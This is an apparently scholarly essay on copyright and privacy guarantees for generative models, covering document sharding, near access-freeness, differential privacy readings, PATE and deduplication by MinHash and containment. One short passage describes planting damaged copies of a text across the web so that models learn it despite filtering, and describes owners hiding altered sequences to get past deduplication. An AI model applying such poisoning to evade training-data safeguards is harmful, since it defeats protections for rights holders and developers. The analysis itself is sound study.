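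Parody shows how hard the strictness is to remove. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied significant parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court excused the copying as parody. A model can hardly parody a song that wasn't in its training data. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that it isn't enough to let the song's safe model train on the song, provided that it produces only lawful results, because the combined model must also stay within k bits of the safe models for all the other protected works. If one of those models was trained without the song and gives the parody a probability of 2^−60, then at k = 3 the combined model can give it at most 2^−57. With two shards this is unavoidable, because the model trained without the song is also the safe model for every other work in the song's shard.

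Cohen agrees with most of this criticism, but says that nobody made the claim it disputes. He does not think a formula can replace copyright law. Any formula will differ from the law somewhere, so its designer has to choose the direction of the errors. Cohen wants a *sufficient* condition, meaning that a model that satisfies it will not infringe. A condition that is too strict can be improved, but one that is too lenient is not sufficient and so fails at its purpose. By this standard, losing the Dillinger theory is tolerable, but failing on Snoopy is not.

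This is a good reply for a developer who adopts a strict rule voluntarily, because the users of one product lose some lawful outputs and can go elsewhere. It would be a bad reply if courts used the same rule to define infringement, since lawful parodies would then count as unlawful. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object most to that use. The reply also doesn't make the rule any less lenient. Cohen addresses leniency by requiring a golden dataset, but if the character counts as the work, such a dataset could contain only one picture of Snoopy.

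Cohen thinks the sharpest legal criticism comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*. They object that copyright law involves no comparison with a model that had no access to the work. A defendant cannot escape liability on the ground that "you would have copied the work from somewhere else" if not from the plaintiff.

Cohen accepts that this defence fails. If an output is substantially similar to a training document, the defendant had access to that document through the model. The similarity may be so striking that the plaintiff does not need to prove access separately. But Cohen still sees value in the guarantee, because it can make similar outputs improbable.

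How much the objection matters therefore depends on the baseline. The combined model outputs the unique passage from the earlier calculation with a probability of about 10^−30, so a copy that needs defending will almost certainly never appear. But q2 draws Snoopy 60 percent of the time, and the bound allows the combined model to draw him up to 67 percent of the time. The only defence left is that another model would have drawn him anyway, and Lee and colleagues reject that argument.

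### Commonness as evidence

The Snoopy problem would disappear if widespread content were always unoriginal, because it would then be correct for the combined model to let it through. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this. Models more readily reproduce elements that occur more often in the training data, and the paper suggests that courts could treat this ease of reproduction as evidence that an element is generic and so has little protection.

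The law gives them some support. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens*, the court let the defendant copy the phrase "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song, because overuse had made it a cliché.

Their own tests are small demonstrations. They trained an image model from scratch on 10,000 pictures that each showed either 2 or 10 circles, then generated 1,000 new ones. Some had other numbers of circles, but 2 and 10 were the most common. They also erased parts of existing pictures and had Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, fill the gaps. In two examples, it replaced something distinctive with something more common. A photograph of a dog on a bench became one of an empty bench. In René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, where an apple hides a man's face, the model replaced the apple with men's faces, and usually did so even when the prompt named the painting.

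The results for language were mixed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74. Given "play it by", it gave "yourself" a higher probability than "ear". Both idioms are free for anyone to use, but the measure identified only the first as free. None of the tests used a famous character, the case where the proposal is most likely to go wrong.

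Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that the training data must reflect the culture accurately, and that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated copies first. They also warn that a model trained on many derivatives of a work may produce infringing output even if the original was not in its training data. In the 2026 paper, several of the same researchers state more explicitly that popularity alone does not end protection. An element loses protection when it becomes generic or functional, while a distinctive character can stay protected however well known it is. Some characters gain protection as their authors develop them.

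Whether common content needs protection depends on how it became common. The phrase "put words in someone's mouth" is common because generations of speakers have used it as ordinary language, while Snoopy is common because many people have reproduced one cartoonist's creation, with or without permission. Neither counting occurrences nor measuring the overlap between models distinguishes these cases. Commonness is reasonable evidence that park benches and stock phrases need no protection, but it is weak evidence for famous characters, whose owners have the most reason to sue. For these characters, someone has to trace where the occurrences came from.

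### Memorisation and copying

Haviv and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using memorisation as a proxy for infringement. A model may memorise telephone numbers, which nobody can copyright, or a stock picture of a mannequin in a T-shirt, which probably has little protection. It may also produce Mario without having memorised any picture of him. A developer who tested a combined model only by trying to extract training documents word for word could find that it no longer reproduced the page from the novel, but miss that it could still produce Snoopy.

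They would rather have an evaluator examine the outputs and ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. Near access-freeness addresses only the question about access.

A German court took a different approach in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, accepting that a model can itself be a copy of the works it has memorised. Haviv and colleagues disagree, because getting the text out takes deliberate effort and often some prior knowledge of it. If the court's view prevails, combining the output probabilities will not remove the developer's liability, because q1 has still memorised the page from the novel, even if the combined model never outputs it. The guarantee from Vyas and colleagues covers only outputs. They leave copying during training, including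 any copies inside the model, to fair use law.

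## Decide whether the promise is about a document or a fact

Copyright does not protect facts, but some facts are secret. Anyone who relies on a document split to keep secrets needs to know whether the guarantee limits the contribution of one document or what a reader can learn from the outputs. Privacy researchers have argued over the same question about differential privacy. Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about what the theorems guarantee.

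### One record more or less

A randomised algorithm A takes a dataset and returns a result, such as a statistic or a trained model. It is ε-*differentially private* if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0 the record makes no difference. At ε = 0.5 it can make a result at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

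For a count, random noise is enough. One record changes the number of sick people in a survey by at most one, so the published number is ε-differentially private if the statistician adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. (This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.)

The inequality resembles near access-freeness, with e^ε in place of 2^k. But Vyas and colleagues point out that differential privacy covers everything the algorithm returns, including a model's weights. A network whose weights encoded the whole training set would violate differential privacy, yet it might not infringe copyright if its outputs were never similar to the protected works.

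### Models that vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) also trains models on disjoint data. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues designed it for classification, such as identifying handwritten digits, in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016).

1. Divide the sensitive records into parts with no record in common, and train a model, called a *teacher*, on each part.
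2. Give every teacher the same public, unlabelled example and count the votes for each label.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each count and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Train a *student* model with the help of these labels, and release only the student.

The student is necessary because the teachers may retain training data, and because every released label uses up some privacy, whereas questions to the finished student use up no more.

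Changing one record changes only one teacher's training data, so at most one vote may move from one label to another. Given the noise, this makes each released label 2γ-differentially private. Without the noise, this guarantee would not hold, because one teacher's vote could change the result when the count is close.

Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels and γ is 0.05, so the noise has scale 20. If the vote is tied, each label wins half the time. If one teacher then switches, the label that lost a vote wins 47.5 percent of the time. If the vote is 225 to 25, the minority label wins about 0.014 percent of the time, and one teacher switching to it raises that only to 0.015 percent.

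Strong agreement therefore causes little privacy loss, and Papernot and colleagues account for this when they calculate ε. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their simple analysis gave an ε of about 5.8 for 100 labels. Taking agreement into account reduced it to 2.04, with a student that was 98 percent accurate. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ε fell from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels.

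*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) argues informally that a prediction shared by most of the models should not depend on any particular piece of training data. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) explains that this is because only one of the models could have been trained on that piece.

This holds for records, but not for the facts they state. Suppose the teachers train on messages between a company's employees, and the question is whether the company is about to be sold. If 225 teachers each have a message that mentions the sale, they will probably all vote yes. Because no single message decides the vote, the accounting will show almost no privacy loss, even though the answer reveals the company's secret.

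### What taking part changes

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a promise that people will not be affected by allowing their data to be used. In its example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums, or the man may learn of the risk and try to quit. The study has revealed something about him, but Dwork and Roth conclude that it did not leak his information, because it would have produced the same finding without his record.

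This is the *causal reading*, in which the promise limits the effect of including a record. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) formalize it in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Their records are correlated because Byron inherited genes from Ada. But if an experimenter replaced Ada's record with a different one, Byron's record would stay the same, so only one input to the algorithm would change.

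Writing do(D_i = d) for an intervention that sets record i to the value d, and O for the result, differential privacy gives

Pr[O = o | do(D_i = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D_i = d′)].

Tschantz and colleagues prove this for any population, however strongly its records depend on one another, so the causal reading doesn't require assuming that records are independent.

The promise requires distinguishing Ada's record from her health. If her genes had been different, Byron's could have been too, and both records could have changed. The effect on the result could then be as large as 2ε.

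### What an outsider can infer

Ada may care less about the effect of her record than about whether her neighbours can discover that she is ill. Under the *inferential reading*, the promise limits what anyone can learn about her from the result. The corresponding inequality looks almost the same, but it uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions:

Pr[O = o | D_i = d] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | D_i = d′].

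An observer who learns Ada's record also learns something about Byron's, so two inputs may differ. Differential privacy implies this inequality if the records are independent. Differential privacy also limits what an observer can learn from the result if he already knows every record but Ada's. If neither condition holds, the inferential guarantee can fail. Tschantz and colleagues list these as points that everyone accepts. The dispute is over whether differential privacy therefore *assumes* independence.

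Mittal argues that it does in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post based on joint work with Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty. Real records come from people who are related, make friends and infect one another. Using data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, the three researchers inferred sensitive location information about a user from differentially private answers and her friendships. Mittal complains that engineers apply differential privacy without checking whether withholding one person's data would keep the secret.

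Taking part can also affect other people's data. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala that Tschantz and colleagues discuss, a man joins a social network and introduces two members, who then connect. Deleting his account and connections leaves the two members' link in place, although it would not exist if he had never joined.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments under Mittal's post that the guarantee holds whether or not the records are independent. It hides the data a person contributes, but not everything that other people's data reveal about that person. He doubted that hiding the latter counts as privacy, because a person's genome reveals a good deal about their relatives' genomes, and it is unclear that the relatives have a right to suppress that person's contribution. Mittal welcomed the distinction but answered that users may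 expect the stronger protection and not get it.

Liu added that their measure shows some leakage even at ε = 0 if the adversary knows how the records depend on one another. But at ε = 0 the answers do not depend on the data at all, so the adversary cannot learn anything from them. This favours McSherry's view that the measure covers more than what the release discloses, though it doesn't help a user whose location a stranger has worked out.

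Under the inferential reading, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary already knows. This is Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "no free lunch" theorem, as Machanavajjhala (2012) summarises it in the lecture slides *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*. For example, if the smoking study teaches insurers anything about smokers, it changes what some insurer can infer about a particular smoker.

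Kifer and Machanavajjhala responded with the *Pufferfish* framework, in which the data holder states the assumptions openly. As *IHP “Nexus” Workshop on Privacy and Security* (2016) explains, the data holder specifies a set of secrets and a class of probability distributions that might have produced the data. The guarantee must hold for every pair of secrets and every distribution in the class. For Ada, one pair would be "Ada has the disease" and "Ada does not have the disease", and the class would include distributions in which mothers and sons share genes.

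This addresses the right problem, but someone has to choose the class of distributions, and the guarantee may fail if the true distribution lies outside it. Mittal's own method adds noise according to how strongly records depend on one another. It assumes the data holder knows exactly how strong that dependence is, and it considers only pairs of records. McSherry objects that nobody can validate the assumption that records are independent, and the same difficulty applies to any precise assumption about how they depend on one another.

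Tschantz and colleagues find both readings useful. They consider a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its developers trained it with differential privacy, each participant would know that her own photograph had little influence on the network. But anyone with the network could apply it to her photograph, whether or not she took part. Refusing to take part would hardly help her unless she persuaded other people to refuse too. The causal reading helps her decide for herself whether to take part, and the inferential reading helps all the participants decide together.

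### Ten relatives and one infection

Suppose Ada and nine relatives spend a weekend together, and a virus infects either all ten or none of them. A health agency then publishes the number of infections in their town, with Laplace noise of scale 2, which gives ε = 0.5. A neighbour who knows the status of everyone in town outside the family subtracts the infections he knows about, which leaves either 0 or 10, plus the noise. Before seeing the number, he thought there was a 1 percent chance that Ada was infected, or odds of 1 to 99.

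A remainder of 10 or more is e^(10/2) = e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely if the family is infected as if it is not. It raises the odds of infection to 148 to 99, a probability of 60 percent. If the family is infected, the remainder is 10 or more half the time.

If Ada withholds her record, the count without noise is 0 or 9. The same remainder then multiplies the odds by e^4.5 ≈ 90.

| Records that reveal the infection | Largest change in the odds | Neighbour's estimate, starting from 1% |
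|---|---|---|
| Ada's alone | 1.65 times | 1.6% |
| Her nine relatives' | 90 times | 48% |
| All ten | 148 times | 60% |

The causal promise holds because 148 divided by 90 is about 1.65, the most that ε = 0.5 allows for Ada's record. But the inferential promise fails because the neighbour's estimate rose from 1 percent to 60 percent, although most of that rise would have happened without her record.

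Kasiviswanathan and Smith, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, use the comparison that underlies the causal result. They compare what an adversary believes after seeing the output with what the adversary would have believed if one person had withheld her record. In the example, they would compare 60 percent with 48 percent instead of 1 percent.

A guarantee against an adversary who knows all the other records does not always protect against adversaries who know less. Someone who knew the nine relatives were infected would already know about Ada, so he would learn nothing new about her from the published number, while the less informed neighbour would learn far more.

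Differential privacy does protect groups, but less strongly. For a group of k records, the bound becomes kε, so ten records at ε = 0.5 have a combined bound of 5. To limit all ten together to a factor of 1.65, the agency would have to use ε = 0.05 and noise of scale 20. It would then struggle to detect an outbreak of ten people. (The same weakening for repeated content is why Cohen needs a golden dataset to derive copyright protection from differential privacy.)

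### Secrets in other people's messages

One person's secret often appears in documents that other people wrote. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's, and removing their whole conversation still leaves his message to Charlie.

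The person a fact is about may not have written the document that contains it. Brown and colleagues found a message in the published emails of the energy company Enron in which an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number.

A developer who trains a language model with differential privacy has to decide what counts as one record. It could be a word, a sentence, a document or everything one user wrote. Brown and colleagues consider the last option much more appropriate than words or sentences, but it still does not cover Alice's divorce. Ideally, adding or removing a whole *secret* would make little difference to the model. But the developer would then have to know where each secret begins and ends, which differential privacy is meant to make unnecessary.

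Group privacy is of little use for a widely shared secret. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. If a model had trained on their emails with an ε of 0.5 for each journalist, the bound for 300 of them would be a factor of e^150, or about 10^65, which is too large to give any useful assurance that the investigation would stay secret. Brown and colleagues note that models often leak less than the proven bounds allow, so the model wouldn't necessarily reveal the investigation.

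Removing duplicates would not help, since the emails need not be copies of one another. A developer also cannot treat information as harmless just because many people have mentioned it. The investigation was as secret with 300 people discussing it as it would have been with two.

Brown and colleagues think differential privacy suits secrets that stay within one person's data, such as a search history, and that training with it is better than training without it. But they reject it as a general guarantee of privacy for language models and recommend training on text that people explicitly intended for the public.

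### What a document split supports

A document split has the same problem with shared secrets as differential privacy, but its protection ends more abruptly. Under differential privacy, each additional record that contains a secret adds ε to the bound. With two shards and the minimum rule, a second document containing the secret leaves the bound unchanged if it is in the same shard as the first, but removes the bound if it is in the other shard.

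| Documents that reveal the secret | Differential privacy, ε = 0.5 per document | Minimum rule with two shards |
|---|---|---|
| One | At most 1.65 times as likely | At most 1/Z times as likely |
| Two in one shard | At most 2.72 times as likely | At most 1/Z times as likely |
| Two in different shards | At most 2.72 times as likely | No bound |
| Ten, some in each shard | At most 148 times as likely | No bound |

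The comparison in the middle column is with the same algorithm run without any of these documents, and in the right-hand column it is with a member model that had none of them.

A document split therefore cannot support the inferential reading. The causal reading requires a limit on what including a document changes, and the guarantee does not provide one. That reading still looks more promising than the inferential one, because the guarantee concerns documents and does not require them to be independent.

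Suppose a question about a secret has a thousand possible answers. The second shard has several documents that reveal the right answer, and q2 gives that answer a probability of 0.8. The first shard has one such document. With that document, q1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Without it, q1 gives every answer a probability of 0.001. Both models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers.

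With the document, the combined model reveals the secret 89 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of a fact in both shards. Without it, the minimums are 0.001 for the right answer and 0.2 for all the wrong ones, and the combined model reveals the secret about 0.5 percent of the time. Including one document makes the model almost 180 times as likely to reveal the secret. A differentially private algorithm could allow this only if ε were at least 5.2. Yet the theorem holds, and k is only 0.15 bits with the document included, because q2 gives the right answer without ever having had that document.

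This can happen because any member model can block an answer by giving it a low probability, and adding one document to that model's training data can be enough to remove the block. PATE limits the influence of a single record by adding noise to the votes. The minimum rule adds no noise, and disjoint training data alone do not make up for its absence. If the document in the first shard is Bob's message to Charlie, including it could cause the combined model to reveal Alice's secret.

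The guarantee is narrower than a general promise about either a document or a fact. It limits how much more likely the combined model is to produce an output than a member model trained without the document. It does not compare the combined model with the one that would exist if the document had been left out of training. It covers a fact only if some member model had no source document for that fact in its training data.

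## Find every source document and keep them together

When documents are split at random, every member model may be trained on a source document for a given item. A developer can prevent this by finding all of the item's source documents and assigning them as a group to one of two shards. The model trained on the other shard can then serve as the safe model. Two shards are enough for a group of any size, whereas m ungrouped documents require m + 1 shards.

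Vyas and colleagues think even an approximate grouping should be enough for most copyrighted works. Whether they are right depends on how the developer finds the groups.

### How groups grow

Suppose a magazine review quotes a page from each of two novels. The review must go in the same shard as each novel, so the two novels end up together even though they have nothing in common. In general, the developer links every two documents that share a protected item, then puts all documents connected by a chain of links into one shard.

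Reviews, anthologies and newspapers can link many works together. If links were random, one giant group would form once documents had more than one link each on average. With an average of c links per document, the group's share of the collection, s, satisfies s = 1 − e^(−c·s), which gives 58 percent for c = 1.5 and 80 percent for c = 2. Real links are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how few links can join most of a collection. Cutting long documents into passages before grouping would help keep groups small, though each model would then learn from shorter stretches of text.

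Grouping duplicates has one advantage over deleting them, which is that a model still trains on any document matched by mistake. A developer who groups can therefore use a looser test for matches, as long as false matches don't link unrelated groups together.

### From identical files to shared passages

The simplest test checks for identical files, so it misses copies that differ by a single character. A finer test checks for identical runs of text within documents. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes a common form of this, in which developers remove any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere in the collection.

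Near-duplicate searches compare documents by their *shingles*, which are overlapping runs of, for example, five words. The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents, J, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that occur in either. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so developers use *MinHash*. A program turns each shingle into a pseudorandom number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each distinct shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two numbers kept match only if both documents contain that shingle. The chance of a match is therefore J.

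Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used MinHash to remove duplicates from a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Each document had 64 MinHash values, split into eight bands of eight. The program flagged two documents as possible duplicates if all eight values matched in at least one band, which has probability 1 − (1 − J^8)^8 for a pair with Jaccard similarity J. Pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more counted as duplicates. Kocur kept the longest document in each cluster and removed the other 418 of the corpus's 298,102 documents, which contained 0.225 percent of the text.

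A small figure like this may mean that there are few copies, or that the search misses many of them. If someone copies a document and changes words in random places, a shingle still matches only if all five of its words are unchanged.

| Words changed | Shingles that survive | Jaccard similarity | Chance that the search proposes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.91 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 0.82 | 85% |
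| 1 in 20 | 77% | 0.63 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.42 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.002% |

Anyone reading the two texts would recognise a copy with one word in twenty changed, but its similarity is well below 0.8.

Jaccard similarity also misses a short document inside a long one. If a poem has 300 shingles and an anthology that reprints it has 30,000, J is only 0.01. *Containment* is the share of one document's shingles that occur in another document or collection, and for the poem it is 100 percent.

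Kocur set aside some documents for testing the trained models, which raises the same problem as dividing documents into shards. After removing near-duplicates, Kocur ran a containment test. Of 2,944 documents drawn at random for testing, 51 had at least 90 percent of their shingles somewhere in the training part. Some were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, with a similarity of about 0.75, just under the near-duplicate threshold. Others were books that two libraries had scanned. Kocur moved every test document with a containment of 50 percent or more back to the training part and repeated the measurement until none remained. This took three rounds and moved 180 documents, about 6 percent of the sample. The near-duplicate search had removed only 0.14 percent of documents.

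If each of these documents has a single match, a random split into two equal shards would separate about half of the pairs. About 3 percent of documents, or about 9,000 of the 294,369 in the cleaned corpus, would then have at least half their shingles in the other shard. This rough estimate could be too high, because the test counts a shingle wherever it occurs, so stock phrases from many unrelated documents also add to a document's containment.

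It could also be too low. Kocur notes that both tests miss two editions of the same work when their spelling differs. Printers of the period wrote both *komisya* and *komisja* for "commission", and later editions use only the second form. Each respelled word changes up to five shingles, so a modern transcription and a scan of the original can have few in common.

### What models learn from altered copies

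A copy that the search misses is harmless if the model learns nothing from it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much models learn from altered copies. They generated passages of 100 tokens, made altered copies of each, and continued training four small language models on text that included them. They then tested how reliably an attacker could use a model's probabilities to tell these passages from similar ones that were not in its training data. They compared the results with those for exact copies to estimate how much of an exact copy's effect one altered copy has.

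| Altered copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 percent of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 percent of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Ten copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore have about the same effect as six exact copies, but Kocur's search would almost never identify such a copy as a possible duplicate of the original.

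Altered copies are also common. The makers of SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, had already removed near-duplicate documents, discarding about half of the original text. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times each. They scanned 5 percent of the collection and estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. A typical sentence will have far fewer altered copies, because they chose sequences with many repeats, but more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

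One example is Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ only in the name and a few details. A developer who grouped documents by this similarity would put all these articles in the same shard, and the other model would learn much less about French villages.

In these experiments, every model trained on altered copies of a passage was also trained on the original. The worrying case in a document split is a shard that has only the altered copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* comes closer to this case, because the researchers removed text that matched memorised sequences before retraining their models. The models had 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the full training data was 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.

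Removing only exact copies deleted 0.05 percent of the tokens, and the retrained models still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. The strictest filter removed every passage that shared a run of five tokens with any of the sequences. This cut completions to about 1 percent but deleted 31 percent of the tokens. A developer who grouped these passages instead would keep the text, but ordinary phrases are often five tokens long, so most of the groups would merge.

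The researchers searched the original training data for close variants of a random sample of the completed sequences, and found some for every sequence in the sample. Many of the sequences that remained after the exact filter came from website templates, such as genealogy pages that differ only in the surname. After stricter filtering, more of the remaining sequences were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

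In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with exact removal as one of ten experiments in a single training run. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. It completed 74.4 percent of 1,000 sequences they had removed, many of them software licences and other boilerplate.

These rates would be much lower for a page from an obscure novel, because both studies started from text that a model had already memorised, and such text tends to have many near-copies. But a much-quoted page from a famous novel may well behave like the boilerplate, since famous quotations were among the sequences that survived removal in the earlier study.

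A model can also learn a passage that no single document contains. In another experiment from that study, the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a recent text of about 1,000 characters, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, produced the original word for word. Someone who wanted a text to get through the minimum rule could plant damaged versions of it across the web, and these would probably end up in both shards.

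Copyright owners have a legitimate reason to do something similar. Shilov and colleagues propose that owners hide altered copies of an invented sequence in their pages, so they can later show that a model trained on those pages. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens out of 100 usually gets the copies past a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens. The model still learns the sequence nearly as well as it would from exact copies.

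### Meaning and authorship

A developer can find texts that say the same thing in different words by comparing their *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a document, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings should connect paraphrases, and possibly editions with different spelling. It can miss a page quoted in a long document about something else, because the list describes the document as a whole. It also connects two reports of the same football match even if neither reporter copied the other.

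Paraphrases matter little if the developer only wants to protect exact wording. In the 2026 study, a paraphrase helped the models learn the original's wording more when it shared more four-token runs with the original, which suggests that they learned it mostly from the words the two texts had in common. Paraphrases matter much more if the developer wants to protect facts. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply the personal details.

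Another way to group documents is by the author listed in the catalogue. This brings together all editions of a work, even when their spelling differs, but it misses other people's quotations, parodies and retellings. It also requires good records. In the Polish corpus, 94 percent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals, which usually have many authors. For 915 documents, the catalogue names a creator who died in 1956 or later, and 849 of these are periodical issues which that person edited. Kocur could not rely on the dates either, because the date field identified none of the thirteen documents scanned from lending collections that hold modern books still in copyright.

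### Works that derive from other works

Two stories by fans of the same novel may share no sentences and no author, and the novel may not be in the collection. They still belong together for copyright purposes because both derive from the novel. Cohen bases his framework on this shared derivation.

He draws a graph with an arrow from one work to another if the second *stems from* the first, meaning that the second depends on the first in a way that matters for copyright. Every work stems from itself. He assumes that a dataset gives access to a work only if something in the dataset stems from that work. Whether one work stems from another is a legal judgement, which he takes as given.

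The operation scrub(D, c) removes from dataset D every document that stems from the copyrighted work c. A model trained on the remaining documents is a safe model for c. Cohen compares it to a "clean room", where engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

A developer with the graph could put all documents that stem from the same copyrighted work into one shard. The other shard would then contain only documents that scrubbing would have kept. This would work even for Snoopy, since every picture of him stems from the same comic strip, but somebody would have to recognise him in every picture, including the ones without a caption.

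Cohen's own guarantee requires a stricter condition, a golden dataset, in which at most one document stems from any given copyrighted work. Such a dataset may contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Vyas and colleagues had used "golden" for a collection whose contents are free of copyright or properly licensed, but Cohen objects that a licence is not enough, because even licensed derivatives could lead a model to copy without one. A golden dataset normally stays golden over time, because expiring copyrights only loosen the condition and no existing document can stem from a future work.

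The guarantee concerns a user who works with the model, possibly over many prompts, and produces a final text or picture. It depends on two quantities:

- N is the number of copyrighted works from which at least one document in the dataset stems.
- β is an upper limit on the user's chance of copying in the clean room. For every copyrighted work c, if the model trained on scrub(D, c), the user's result would be substantially similar to c, or to a copyrighted work from which nothing in the dataset stems, with probability at most β.

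If the dataset is golden and the training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ, the probability that the result copies any copyrighted work is at most

(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Because the dataset is golden, scrubbing c removes at most one document.
2. Differential privacy limits the effect of one document, so the user copies c with probability at most e^ε · β + δ.
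3. Adding this up over the N works gives N · (e^ε · β + δ).
4. The copyrighted works from which nothing in the dataset stems add at most β in total.

If δ is zero, the bound is about e^ε · N · β.

Cohen illustrates the formula with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. In his example, Stephen King accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of copying in his next bestseller, and someone writing a wedding toast accepts one in ten. Cohen puts the β they need at about 10^−15 and 10^−6, but his formula requires smaller values. The multiplier is e^5, or about 148, times 200,000, which is about 3 × 10^7. Dividing the two acceptable risks by it gives about 3 × 10^−17 for King and 3 × 10^−9 for the toast. With a β of 10^−6, the bound for the toast would be about 30, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1.

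Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^−6 or 10^−9. At ε = 5 and δ = 0, the formula then gives these bounds:

| Copyrighted works, N | Bound at β = 10^−6 | Bound at β = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (above 1) | 0.15% |
| 200,000 | None (above 1) | 3% |
| 10 million | None (above 1) | None (above 1) |

The other term can also make the bound useless. With 200,000 works, a δ of one in a million adds 20 percentage points. Cohen admits that nobody, not even the user, can check β. But he considers the factor N far too pessimistic, because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Counting only works whose ideas are close to what the user is making could greatly reduce N.

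Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a foundation model is "hopeless". Experts could help decide whether two particular items stem from the same copyrighted work. But 30,000 items form about 450 million pairs, so experts could check only the pairs that software picked out, and the software would have the blind spots described above. Cohen sees more promise in fine-tuning, which needs less data. A developer could also commission new works or buy data from suppliers who record what each item derives from.

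The verdict applies to grouping as well. A developer who groups documents can keep all of them, but still has to know which ones stem from the same work. Finding the documents for only some works still helps, since the protection holds for every work whose documents the developer has found. Tracing one work is also much easier than tracing all of them. Cohen uses this in a proposal for sharing the costs of infringement, in which the company that provides the model pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts would then have to search the data only for the work in dispute.

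### Why grouping fails for widely known facts

Even a perfect graph of this kind has no arrow between the two reporters' independent investigations of the same question, because neither report derives from the other and they share no copyrighted source. A golden dataset could contain hundreds of such reports. Leaving out the arrows is correct for copyright, but it doesn't prevent the models from learning the fact that the reports share.

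To protect a fact, the developer would need a different graph, with a line between any two documents that reveal it. Because the sources are independent, the developer can't trace one to the next through shared wording, a shared author or a shared original work, and has to search the whole collection for the fact itself. That search has to include documents that reveal the fact without stating it. For example, a visitor's guide that gives directions to the French parliament in Paris gives a model strong evidence that Paris is the capital of France.

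Suppose the developer finds every document that reveals the capital of France. There are 900 of them among 1,000 documents about the country, and the developer puts all 900 in the first shard. The developer divides the other 100 equally between the two shards, so the second has 50 documents about France instead of the roughly 500 it would have had under a random split. The 900 documents also describe France's history, food and rivers, so the second model loses much of this knowledge along with the name of the capital. The combined model then loses much of it too.

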